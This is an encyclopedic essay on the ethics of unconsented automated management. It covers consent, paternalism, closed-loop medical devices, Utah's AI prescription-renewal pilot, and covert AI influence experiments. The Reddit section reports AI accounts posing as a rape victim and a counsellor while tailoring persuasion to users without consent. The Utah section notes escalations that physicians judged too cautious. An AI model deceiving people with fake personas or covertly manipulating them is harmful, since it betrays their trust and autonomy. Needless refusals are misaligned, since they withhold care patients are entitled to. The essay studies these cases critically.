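# The Ethics of Automated Management of Health and Behaviour Without Consent

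## Consent, paternalism and automated management

Automated management of health and behaviour is the use of devices and software to choose and carry out interventions on a person, for example by setting a drug dose, timing an alarm or deciding which option a screen shows her first. Two older debates apply to it. In medical ethics the central requirement is informed consent, meaning voluntary permission from a person who is able to decide and who understands the intervention, its risks and the alternatives. Political philosophers have argued mostly about paternalism, which is interference with a person, without her consent, for her own good. Automated management is unconsented when the person has not given informed consent.

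The Hippocratic writings of ancient Greece include advice to physicians to conceal most things from the patient, and informed consent became dominant only during the 20th century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. A substantial intervention on an adult with capacity is now impermissible without her consent, even if doctors recommend it and even if she agreed to it several times before changing her mind. The exception is when third parties are in severe danger.

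### Sensing, inference, decision, action

Automation means that a device or system independently does a job that a human used to do. This is roughly the definition in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sorts such jobs into four types: acquiring information (sensing), analysing it (inference), selecting an action (decision) and carrying it out (action).

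For example, a dispenser in the home of an elderly woman who sleeps badly might mix her medicines, including a sedative, into a drink each evening. A mattress sensor and a wristband record her movement, breathing and heart rate (sensing). Software estimates from this how agitated or drowsy she is (inference), chooses that night's dose (decision) and releases it into the cup (action). The following night's readings partly reflect that dose, and the cycle starts again. If no human decides anything within a cycle, the dispenser is a closed-loop system. Its operator is whoever sets its goals and limits, whether a clinic, a company or a relative.

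Parasuraman and colleagues treat each of the four functions as something designers can automate to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The degree matters for consent. If the same dispenser sensed and inferred by itself but showed the woman a proposed dose for approval, she could refuse it each evening. When the whole cycle is automated, nobody asks her about individual doses, so any permission she gives has to cover a rule for choosing them.

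The FAA guidance also calls for an automated system to keep its user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output. It is unclear who the dispenser's user is. A nurse at the clinic may watch a dashboard while the woman drinks what is in the cup, so a design could meet the standard for the nurse without informing the woman.

### The elements of informed consent

*Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) lists the five elements usually given in bioethics: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence (also called capacity) and consent. The last is better called authorisation because, as Beauchamp and Faden point out, a patient can yield to a doctor's plan, or comply with it, without authorising it.

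The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consent lists three standards courts have used to decide how much a patient should be told: what professionals in the field conventionally mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, and what this particular patient would find relevant given her own, possibly eccentric, idea of a good life. The professional standard is weak for a new kind of device because there may be no convention yet. A reasonable patient would surely want to know that her sedative dose changes from night to night.

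Understanding is a separate element of consent because people often do not understand what is disclosed to them. Many people who join clinical trials do not realise that they might receive a placebo, and a form that lists every serious risk can be too long to take in.

Consent is not voluntary if it is coerced. Most philosophers define coercion, roughly, as threatening to make a person seriously worse off than she is or ought to be unless she agrees. It is less settled which other influences make consent involuntary. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, a systematic review, defines voluntariness in a way that also rules out persuasion. Beauchamp and Faden rule out only influences that control the person or engineer the outcome. Their narrower exclusion seems more workable, since few people think a patient's consent is void because her doctor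 persuaded her by arguing for the treatment.

Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made. *How to effectively obtain informed consent in trauma patients* includes in its definition appreciating the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding or not deciding. Capacity also varies with the task and context and changes over time, as *Autonomy of the child in the South African context* notes. The woman might be able to decide about her sedative at noon but not at midnight, or to choose her meals but not her medicines. A sedative can itself reduce a person's capacity to consent to further doses.

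A person must give authorisation intentionally and know that she is giving it. According to *Evaluating the quality of informed consent and contemporary clinical practices*, an article on South African doctors, a patient may withdraw consent at any time, and a change of circumstances can undo it unless someone tells her of the change and obtains her approval.

Beauchamp and Faden distinguish this demanding sense of informed consent, an autonomous authorisation, from a second sense, approval that satisfies an institution's rules. Either can occur without the other. A thoughtful minor may autonomously authorise a treatment but be too young to consent legally, while an adult may sign a valid form without understanding it. They cite a 1982 survey in which only 26 percent of US physicians connected informed consent with the patient's giving permission, and most seemed to think of it as the doctor's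 explanation to the patient. A ticked box on a device's set-up screen can likewise be mistaken for autonomous authorisation.

A person may not have consented because nobody asked her, she was asked but told too little, she lacked the capacity to decide, her refusal was overridden, or she was deceived. These failures vary in seriousness, even within each kind. For example, most people accept that governments change traffic rules without asking every citizen, even when the changes affect accident rates on a large scale. But a surgeon who tries an experimental procedure on an anaesthetised patient without asking her first commits a gross violation.

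### Four versions of the dispenser

The dispenser's hardware and software can stay exactly the same while the woman's position changes:

1. She agreed to dose changes within stated limits.
2. She agreed to the dispenser, but nobody told her that doses change.
3. She lacks the capacity to decide about the sedative.
4. She has capacity and has refused the sedative, and the dispenser adds it to her drink in secret.

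Version 1 looks like ordinary consent, except that the woman has agreed to a range of doses rather than a specific one. Bioethicists usually disapprove of general consent, in which a patient agrees to whatever the doctor thinks appropriate, and prefer consent to specific interventions. If the range is narrow and she understands what raises or lowers the dose, her agreement is about as specific as consent to a course of tablets "as needed". If the limits exclude almost nothing, she has in effect given the operator general consent. And if the operator can widen the limits without asking her, she is exposed to what political philosophers call domination, a power to interfere that she cannot control, whether or not anyone uses it.

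In version 2, she authorised a machine to hand out her medicine, but it also prescribes within a range. Her consent covers only the dispensing. She was also deceived if this information was deliberately left out of the leaflet so that she would go on believing the dose was fixed, even if every printed sentence was true. If it was left out by oversight, the disclosure was inadequate but not deceptive.

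Versions 3 and 4 have a close precedent in care homes and hospitals, where staff sometimes hide medicine in food or drink. *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry* describes a survey from 2000 that found the practice in 71 percent of 34 English settings caring for people with dementia. English guidance now allows it only for patients who lack capacity, and calls for a capacity assessment, a formal meeting about the patient's best interests, and a pharmacist's advice on how to hide the drug safely. In *Natural language processing application to identify covert administration of medicines*, Majkic, Sanyal and colleagues (2026) searched the records of a large London mental health trust and found evidence of both the assessment and the meeting for 41 of 43 patients. That is good compliance, but the search could find only covert dosing that staff had recorded. It also found one further case, in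 which a family secretly medicated a relative with no professional involved.

So version 3 might be lawful in England if the operator went through those steps, and version 4 falls outside the guidance. In practice the two are harder to tell apart. Garratt, Tolton and colleagues (2026), in *Medication refusal in residential aged care homes*, interviewed 26 Australian care workers, residents and relatives. Competent residents there have the right to refuse medicine without giving a reason, yet the researchers titled one of their three themes "Competent to say yes, but not to say no". The small sample gives little indication of how often this happens, but it does show that a refusal can have a reason a sensor would miss. One worker remembered a man who sometimes declined his diuretic when he was going out because he did not want to keep looking for a toilet.

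### Paternalism and the other reasons for overriding someone

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), proposes three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing, or omitting, Z when:

- Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
- X acts without Y's consent;
- X acts only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

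Dworkin finds the interference condition the hardest to define. His clear cases include physical compulsion, lying, and withholding information the person has a right to. In a 1972 paper he spoke only of interference with liberty of action, but *Internal and External Paternalism* includes a definition that expressly adds interference with a person's decision-making. The dispenser case shows why the wider definition is needed. In version 2, the machine doesn't block anything the woman tries to do, but it prevents her from making a decision by keeping her from knowing there is one to make.

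A nudge is a borderline case of this condition. It changes how options are presented in a way that predictably alters choices, without removing any option or greatly changing its cost. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularized the idea, gave examples such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out, or putting healthy food at eye level in a school cafeteria. It would be a nudge if the dispenser's screen preselected the lower dose and let the woman change it with one touch. Altering what is in the cup without telling her is not a nudge, because it gives her no options to choose from.

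The consent condition covers any action taken without a person's consent, not only action against her refusal. Dworkin notes that a person may neither consent nor decline because she is unaware of what is happening. Versions 2 and 4 therefore both meet the condition, although the woman said no only in version 4. Version 1 does not meet it, because she consented.

The third condition concerns the operator's aim. Suppose the dispenser raises the dose on nights when the woman gets up repeatedly. The operator may want to prevent her from falling, to stop her from leaving the gas on in a block of flats, or to reduce night-time call-outs. The readings and the dose could be identical in all three cases, but only the first is paternalism. The second is protection of others, and the third serves the operator's interest, however the operator describes it. The third aim is realistic, since Garratt and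 colleagues cite earlier studies in which residents who did not take their medicine needed more nursing time.

The aim has to come from the people who chose the target and the limits, as nobody can infer it from the machine's output. In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) place the duties on those people too, arguing that an AI system cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone. The people who set up such a system will often have mixed aims. Dworkin himself wonders whether "only because" is too strict, since a legislature may pass a law for paternalistic reasons when other reasons would have been enough. A rough check for the dispenser is to ask whether the operator would keep the same setting if it made the woman safer but increased the number of call-outs.

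The difference between the aims matters because of John Stuart Mill's harm principle. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that only preventing harm to others can justify forcing an adult to act or to refrain from acting. "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant," Mill writes, though others may reason with him, persuade him or entreat him. The principle states a necessary condition, so a real danger to the neighbours may justify interference, but the principle does not settle how much sedative is proportionate. An operator's convenience does not meet the condition. Mill was suspicious of people who profit from another's bad choices, and he thought the drink trade's interest in promoting intemperance justified state restrictions on it.

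Mill wrote about compulsion by law and public opinion, but his reasons also apply to a hidden drug. He argued that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that what she chooses is desirable or at least endurable to her, and that her good is on the whole best served by letting her pursue it in her own way. Secret dosing disregards that evidence in version 4, and in version 2 it prevents her from making the choice that would provide it. For the same reason, Mill denied that anyone can validly sell himself into slavery, because the sale gives up all later use of the freedom that justified letting him choose. A milder form of that objection would apply if the woman agreed to the dispenser and could never revoke her agreement.

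Some people accept a degree of paternalism without rejecting Mill entirely. Soft paternalism permits overriding a choice only if it is uninformed, involuntary or made without capacity. Mill's own example is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge who cannot be warned (in Dworkin's version, because he speaks only Japanese). A soft paternalist may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, but must let him go if he knows and still wants to cross. Hard paternalism holds that it is sometimes permissible to stop him even then.

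Acting for the woman's good in version 3 is soft paternalism. Version 4 is hard paternalism if her refusal is informed, say because she would rather lie awake than feel foggy in the morning. If she refuses because she wrongly believes that the pills contain something she is allergic to, a soft paternalist has grounds to intervene, but the obvious intervention is to correct the mistake and then respect her answer, which secret dosing does not do. Medical practice sometimes forbids interventions that soft paternalism would allow. The encyclopedia's entry on consent describes an adult with capacity who refuses safe, urgent surgery because he simply misunderstands the facts, when there is no time left to convince him. Although his refusal is not really informed, present practice still forbids strapping him to the bed.

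The same entry raises the possibility that patients will refuse interventions that highly reliable algorithms or language models predict they will be glad they had. A hard paternalist would treat such a prediction as a reason to go ahead despite the refusal, while a soft paternalist would tell the patient about it before she decides.

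## Machines that monitor patients and deliver treatment

Automated insulin delivery is a close real-world counterpart to version 1 of the dispenser, in which the woman agreed to dose changes within stated limits. People with diabetes choose these systems, train to use them and wear them knowingly. Patients also normally agree to brain stimulators and sensor pills, and patients in Utah's prescription pilot request each renewal themselves. None of this is covert treatment, but even a willing patient may not have consented to everything a system does, and the part they haven't consented to depends on the system.

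### Automated insulin delivery

A sensor under the skin estimates the wearer's glucose about every five minutes (sensing). Software predicts where the level is heading (inference) and sets the next small dose of insulin (decision), which a pump delivers (action). With the Omnipod 5, a widely used system, the wearer picks a target between 110 and 150 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood. Engineers call most of these systems hybrid closed loops because the wearer still has to tell them about meals. Between meals, nobody approves the individual doses. The software makes about 288 dosing decisions a day, or about 105,000 a year.

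*A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva et al., 2025) followed 319 people for 13 weeks. Those using the automated system increased their time in the recommended glucose range from 48 to 64 percent, or by nearly four hours a day. The comparison group, who wore glucose sensors but kept their usual way of taking insulin, went from 51 to 52 percent. Thirteen weeks is short for a disease that lasts decades, but the gain is large, and wearers can check on their own screens whether they are benefiting.

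How much a user can refuse depends on the model of insulin delivery system. An Omnipod 5 user can switch to manual mode and set her own doses. The iLet starts from the user's body weight and adapts from there. She can choose among a few glucose targets and describe a meal as smaller or larger than usual, but she cannot set a dose, so she can refuse one only by stopping use of the system. She has delegated more than the Omnipod 5 user, but her consent is no less valid if she knew this beforehand.

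Consent to these machines is most likely to fail at the sensing step. A person who sleeps on her glucose sensor can press on it hard enough to cause a falsely low reading, and the pump then cuts her insulin. Her consent still holds if she was warned about this kind of error. But if nobody told her that readings can be wrong, she agreed to a more reliable machine than the one she is wearing, and she has no reason to do a finger-prick test when she feels unwell.

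### Brain stimulators that respond to recordings

The responsive neurostimulator made by the US company NeuroPace treats epilepsy that drugs have not controlled. A surgeon implants it in the skull, with electrodes where the patient's seizures begin. A physician programs the patterns of electrical activity it should respond to and the strength of its pulses. The device then records brain activity continuously and sends a brief pulse on its own when it detects one of those patterns, often hundreds of times a day.

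Morrell reported the main trial in *Responsive cortical stimulation for the treatment of medically intractable partial epilepsy* (2011). All 191 patients had the implant, but only half had stimulation switched on during the three-month blinded period. Seizures fell by 37.9 percent with stimulation and 17.3 percent without. In *Nine-year prospective efficacy and safety of brain-responsive neurostimulation for focal epilepsy* (2020), Nair and colleagues found a median reduction of 75 percent after nine years. That study had no comparison group, and patients who benefited little had more reason to drop out.

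Patients generally cannot feel the pulses, which made a blinded trial possible but is a disadvantage for consent. An insulin user can see each dose on her screen, but a person with the implant has no comparable way to notice a pulse and object to it. She can suspend stimulation for as long as she holds a magnet over the device, and she can ask her physician to change the settings or switch the device off. Her control over the decision step therefore depends on her physician explaining what the device treats as a warning sign and how often it is wrong.

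Stimulators for Parkinson's disease now work in a similar way. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a Medtronic system that raises and lowers its current in response to brain signals. The current stays between limits in the sense of version 1, except that a clinician sets them.

An implant also raises the question of how easy refusal should be. In *The Heart of the Matter*, Burton, Clayville and colleagues describe a fictional patient, Joe, who has early dementia, a pacemaker and a defibrillator that can restart his heart. After hearing that restarting it would be very painful, Joe asks his doctor to turn the defibrillator off at his next visit. At home he changes his mind. They ask how Joe can change his directives once someone has entered them, and whether he feels able to opt out after opting in. The case also shows the danger of making refusal too easy. If Joe could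 have turned the defibrillator off from his phone in the consulting room, he would have acted on a decision he soon reversed.

### Pills that report when a patient swallows them

Abilify MyCite, which the FDA approved in 2017, is the antipsychotic aripiprazole with a sensor the size of a grain of sand in each tablet. Stomach fluid activates the sensor, a patch on the patient's torso picks up its signal, and a phone app logs the time. The patch also records activity, and the patient can enter her mood and how well she rested. The system mainly automates sensing, and does not choose the dose or deliver any drug beyond the tablet she swallows.

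The patient must therefore consent separately to the drug and to the monitoring. She can refuse the monitoring and take ordinary aripiprazole. If she accepts it, she decides in the app which relatives and clinicians see her data, and can later withdraw their access. Her choice to share would no longer be free if a hospital made it a condition of discharge, even though the app's settings would look the same.

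The evidence that the pill helps is weak. When the FDA approved it, the agency said it had not been shown to improve adherence, and warned against relying on it for real-time or emergency monitoring because the signal can arrive late or not at all. In a later trial in people with schizophrenia, Cohen and colleagues (2022) reported that about 10 percent had a psychiatric hospital stay in the comparison period before they started using the system, and none did in their first three months of use. The trial had no control group, and patients often enter such trials after a bad spell, when some improvement is likely anyway.

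A missing signal is also easy to misread. It can mean that the patient refused the tablet, forgot it, or swallowed it while the patch was loose. If she refused, she may have had as good a reason as the man who skipped his diuretic. If a clinician treats the missing signal as a symptom of relapse, the patient may face a decision based on an inference she never agreed to let anyone make.

### AI renewal of prescriptions in Utah

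In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The patient confirms that she is in the state, picks a medicine she already takes and answers clinical questions, and the software checks her prescription history. Each renewal costs $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

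The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a physician. Only a physician can start a medicine or change its dose or frequency, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The list of eligible drugs, about 190 at the start, excludes controlled substances. In the first phase, a physician checks each renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. Early news reports described renewal without physician involvement, which is planned for later phases. In the second phase, the system may send renewals directly, and the company will check 10 percent of cases.

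The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had made it, and in April asked for the pilot to be suspended. The board argued that renewing a prescription takes clinical judgement about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every refill. Physician review answers the concern about the first phase, but the board's argument applies more strongly to the second.

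Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports figures for the first five months:

- The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations.
- After a second physician looked at the disputed recommendations, at least one of the two had approved 97 percent.
- The system declined to renew in the other 28 percent of cases and escalated them. Physicians thought 31 percent of these escalations too cautious.

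The 91 percent is the more informative agreement figure, because the second physician saw only cases that the first had not approved, so a second look could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not learn of a symptom it had failed to ask about. Utah's AI office has begun an independent review. Doctronic's other headline figure, a 99.2 percent match with clinicians' treatment plans, comes from 500 urgent-care consultations, a different task from renewal.

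About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence of benefit yet.

Before its system discusses a patient's request, Doctronic must give her its name and contact details and tell her that she is dealing with generative AI, exactly how the company will use and share her data, and how to complain to the state. She must acknowledge receiving this information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets these requirements. It does not list the risks of renewing without a check-up, the alternatives, or whether a physician will look at her renewal before it goes out among the required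 disclosures. Other disclosure laws still apply, and the system may cover some of these points in conversation. But acknowledging the required disclosures is closer to Beauchamp and Faden's institutional sense of consent than to autonomous authorisation.

The most important gap concerns the information available to the system, which comes from pharmacy dispensing records and the patient's own answers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that a full health record may also hold recent laboratory results, blood pressure trends, new diagnoses and notes that a doctor has stopped a drug. Suppose a specialist told a patient last month to halve her blood pressure tablets, and she half-remembers this. The dispensing record still shows the old dose. If she assumes the system has the specialist's letter, she has misunderstood what she is consenting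 to.

The office argues that many ordinary renewals rest on equally little information. Most US states let pharmacists extend some prescriptions from the dispensing history alone, and a busy clinic may approve refills with little review. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the system with an ideal doctor. However, the memorandum concedes that a pharmacist at least speaks to the patient in person, and that a patient's history over time matters most in chronic disease, which is the pilot's target.

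The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to let it retrieve their records or to book a free video appointment, and that it note the reason if they decline both. It also recommended deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service saying that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The same terms denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed. Patients who accepted the terms were in effect told that they were not receiving medical care, even though the system did part of a doctor's job. The office now says that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

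Patients can refuse treatment more easily under Utah's automated prescription renewal than with an implant. The system acts only when a patient asks for a renewal. She can demand a human at any point without giving a reason, and she can choose not to take the tablets.

### One consent, thousands of decisions

A person who uses an automated insulin system agrees to it once, and it then makes 105,000 decisions a year. The number alone does not invalidate her consent. A surgical patient signs one form, the anaesthetist adjusts her drugs minute by minute for hours, and nobody thinks her consent was inadequate. But an operation ends the same day, and the patient cannot be asked about each adjustment because she is unconscious. A device may run for years while its wearer is awake and can be asked again, and in that time her health, her wishes and the device's software all change.

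Consent to a rule covers the acts done under it if the person knew that a machine would choose, understood the limits and what determines the choice within them, and can still stop the machine. Suppose that in version 1 of the dispenser, the woman agreed to any dose from zero to two milligrams of sedative a night, depending on how restless she is. She has then authorised a dose of 1.3 milligrams on Tuesday, although she could not have predicted it. In version 2, nobody told her that doses change, so she has not consented even to small adjustments that do her good. When the machine chooses the dose she expected, she gets what she agreed to only by coincidence.

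Even in version 1, the woman could receive two milligrams every night for a year without exceeding the nightly limit. She may have expected the top dose only on occasional bad nights, and steady use of many sedatives carries a risk of dependence that occasional use does not. Although she consented to each dose, she arguably did not consent to this pattern. A limit on the monthly total would fix this, as would a rule that she must be asked again after a run of high doses.

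*Ethics of the health-related internet of things* (Mittelstadt, 2017) reviews 128 publications on connected health devices. Mittelstadt notes that people can stop noticing sensors in their home, and that consent loses its validity if they forget they are being monitored. He suggests renewing consent from time to time. But a pump that required approval for every dose would wake its wearer all night, and people who face constant prompts stop reading them. It seems better to ask for consent again when something has changed, with an occasional reminder in between.

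Software updates are the hardest kind of change for consent to cover. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes two problems with consenting to the use of one's data to train generative AI. People cannot foresee everything a system will do with their data (the scope problem), and the system keeps changing after they agree (the temporality problem). The paper contrasts this with medicine, where a procedure has known risks and a defined end. A closed-loop device has no defined end, so part of the argument applies to it too. But the patient has one advantage, because she can usually stop the device from giving the next dose, while a person's data is very hard to remove from a trained model.

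Three possible updates to the dispenser in version 1 show when a change requires new consent. The first enlarges the text on the screen, which doesn't affect her consent. The second raises the nightly maximum from two milligrams to three, and she never agreed to the extra milligram. The third keeps the old limits but changes how the software measures restlessness, so that her usual dose rises from half a milligram to one and a half. The manufacturer could argue that she accepted any dose up to two milligrams. She could reply that she accepted a way of choosing doses, which the company has replaced. Her reply is stronger if the leaflet gave the usual dose as about half a milligram, because she relied on that when she agreed. In that case, the company should ask for her consent again.

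When the insulin pump maker Tandem Diabetes Care offered existing US users software that would adjust their insulin automatically, they needed a new prescription and training before installing it, which gave them another chance to decline. In 2024 the company released a routine update to its iPhone app. A fault made the app crash and restart repeatedly, which drained the pump's battery and could stop insulin delivery. The FDA reported 224 injuries in its recall notice. Hardly anyone would have thought that update important enough to need consent, so whether a manufacturer classes an update as major or minor is a poor guide to whether it can hurt people.

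The rule in Utah can change too. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found some escalations overcautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's answer that it is not rushing to reduce caution. It also reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received. The director of Utah's AI office can approve changes to Doctronic's protocol in writing after consulting the licensing division.

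The changes that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists so far have made the pilot stricter. Doctronic originally needed 250 filled prescriptions in total before it could move to the second phase, and it now needs 250 in each group of medicines. The office has also removed two drugs from the list. But the wider programme has grown beyond refills, so a patient who has heard that Utah's AI "only does refills" would now be mistaken. A separate pilot lets software from Nolla Health diagnose mild acne and start treatment with creams and gels, at first with two physicians approving every prescription. This pilot has a new agreement with its own review, so it is not the unscrutinised change Mello warned of.

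Every Doctronic renewal starts with a request, which gives the company a natural time to tell a returning patient what has changed. An implant that runs day and night offers no such moment. A physician might have checked the patient's first renewal, while her second goes straight to the pharmacy. The disclosures listed in the agreement do not require Doctronic to tell her about this change.

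## Machines that steer behaviour without asking

Search engines, news feeds and chatbots influence behaviour through what people see or read, whereas an insulin pump acts on its wearer's body. Nobody forces people to click a link, order a meal or give to a charity, so it is easy to overlook whether they agreed to be influenced. Pump wearers choose to put on their device and are trained to use it, but most people who open a news feed have never agreed to let its operator change how they behave.

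### Ranking, defaults, prompts and rerouting

A meal-delivery app whose operator wants customers to eat better can steer them in several ways. It can list salads above burgers (ranking) or add water to every order unless the customer picks another drink (a default). It can message a customer at twenty to six, just before she usually orders (a timed prompt). A chatbot can argue for lentils using what the company knows about her health (personalised persuasion). If she picks a burger anyway, the app can suggest a smaller one from a nearer kitchen (rerouting). None of these methods removes a dish from the menu or changes its price.

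Ranking works because people look at only a small part of what is available. The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, notes that a search may return hundreds of thousands of web pages, but most users visit only those on the first page or two of results. The average Facebook user at the time had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at 300, and the ranking largely determined which 300.

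*Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* (Jacobs, 2019) discusses the GlowCap, a pill-bottle cap that prompts the user by flashing orange when a dose is due. With the user's permission, the company can also send relatives a report on how reliably the user takes the medicine. Jacobs imagines Miriam, an 88-year-old who depends on her family's care. This dependence may make her reluctant to refuse them the reports, although they could use the reports to decide that she belongs in a nursing home.

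Software has some advantages over a human who gives the same reminders. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of AI persuasion, points out that an AI system urging a patient to exercise never tires, can check in as often as works best, and can adjust its message using its experience with every other patient.

### Hypernudging

Yeung's term "hypernudge" describes nudging in which software continually adjusts the options a person sees, using data about her and other people. A speed hump is an ordinary, static nudge that slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps, by contrast, suggests a route to one driver, and if she ignores a turn, it uses her new position and live traffic to suggest another route, which she is also free to ignore.

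According to Yeung, the data from each response have three uses. The system adjusts what this user sees next, the operator can store the data for other purposes, and trends across the population change what each person sees. A customer of the meal app who ignores salads on Fridays might stop seeing them on Fridays. The company might sell advertising based on her Friday habits, and if thousands of other customers respond to the word "crispy", the app will start showing it to her too.

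Like the dispenser, the app runs a closed loop in which no employee decides anything within a cycle, but it only makes suggestions, which a customer can decline. A patient's refusal of a sedative ought to settle the matter, whereas if a customer refuses a salad, the app can use that refusal to adjust how it offers the next one. Turning down every suggestion therefore doesn't stop the app from trying to steer her.

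Yeung also stresses scale. A speed hump affects a vehicle or two at a time, while one change by Facebook can reach millions of people at once. Yeung calls this kind of influence extraordinarily strong, but the best-known experiment on it found a very small effect.

### Facebook's altered news feeds

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to test whether emotions spread between people online. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) describe the method in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. For some users, the feed left out each positive post with a probability between 10 and 90 percent, depending on the user. For others it left out negative posts, and control groups lost a similar share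 of posts at random. The missing posts stayed visible on friends' own pages.

Per thousand words in their own posts, people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word, and those who saw fewer negative posts used about 0.7 fewer negative words. Word counts are a crude measure of mood, because a phrase like "not happy" contains a positive word.

Kramer and colleagues claimed that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they joined. Facebook defended the experiment as an attempt to make its service more relevant and engaging. In an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Inder Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, accepted that a private company did not have to follow the US rules on research with human subjects, but was still concerned that Facebook might not have followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting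 people opt out.

Yeung replies that users could not have expected an emotional experiment when they accepted the policy. Facebook probably had not thought of it either, so the policy could not have described it. But the company could have told the affected users beforehand and let them decline. Few people read such policies anyway, and Yeung cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person accepts would take 244 hours a year.

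The experiment's small effect cannot have justified running it, because the researchers ran it to find out how large the effect would be. Facebook's chief technology officer later admitted that the company had mishandled the study and announced an internal review process for future ones.

### AI-written support on Koko

Koko is an online service on which people in distress ask for support and other users reply. In October 2022 it let repliers use GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to draft messages, which they could edit, send or reject. About 4,000 people were involved and repliers sent some 30,000 of these messages, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*. Koko stopped after a few days because its co-founder, Rob Morris, found the messages "kind of sterile".

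Morris announced the trial on Twitter in January 2023. He wrote that users had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those written by humans alone, and that response times had halved. The people replying chose which drafts to send, so the ratings probably overstate the quality of the software's drafts. High ratings also do not show that the messages helped.

Morris also tweeted that the approach "didn't work" after people learned that a machine had helped write the messages. Many readers took this to mean that Koko had not told its users. Morris told Gizmodo that "people" meant himself and his team. Koko had explained the feature when users joined, he said, and each message carried a note that the sender had written it with Koko Bot. His account is hard to reconcile with Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed*, which reports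 that the company's leaders found users disliked the replies once they knew about the AI.

The bioethicist Arthur Caplan called using the technology without informing users "grossly unethical", according to Canadian Healthcare Technology. That criticism fails if Morris is right about the notes. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, made a criticism that does not depend on whether Morris is right. He told Gizmodo that anyone who goes beyond standard care should be extremely cautious and "overly disclose", particularly to people seeking help in an emergency. Koko did not seek review by an ethics board. A note attached to a message also comes too late for the recipient to refuse that message, although she can refuse the next one.

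### AI debaters on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which has about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison (2025) notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. The Express Tribune reports more than 1,700 such comments in *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The accounts' personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers tailored some comments to the poster's age, sex, ethnicity and politics, using a second model to guess these from earlier posts.

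Members of the forum award a mark to comments that change their view. The researchers' draft paper reported that the AI comments earned this mark three to six times as often as human ones. The researchers decided not to publish, so no journal has checked the figure.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers said they had reviewed every comment for harm and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but thought the subject was important enough to justify it. A university ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but saw no reason to suppress the findings, because it considered the risks minimal.

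The moderators replied that they often help researchers who approach them first, and that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, rejected the idea that deceiving people without their consent is low risk. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University pointed out that members may stop trusting that they are talking to people, a harm that reviewing individual comments could not catch. The forum depends on that trust. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, which Gilbert wrote with two colleagues, condemns the Zurich study but defends experiments on platforms in general.

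### How persuasive AI is in 2026

The Zurich team's claim that they had to deceive people looks weaker because a larger set of experiments recruited volunteers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Unlike the Reddit users, all of these participants gave informed consent, though nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The Zurich team could answer that paid survey participants differ from people posting their real opinions on a forum, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit.

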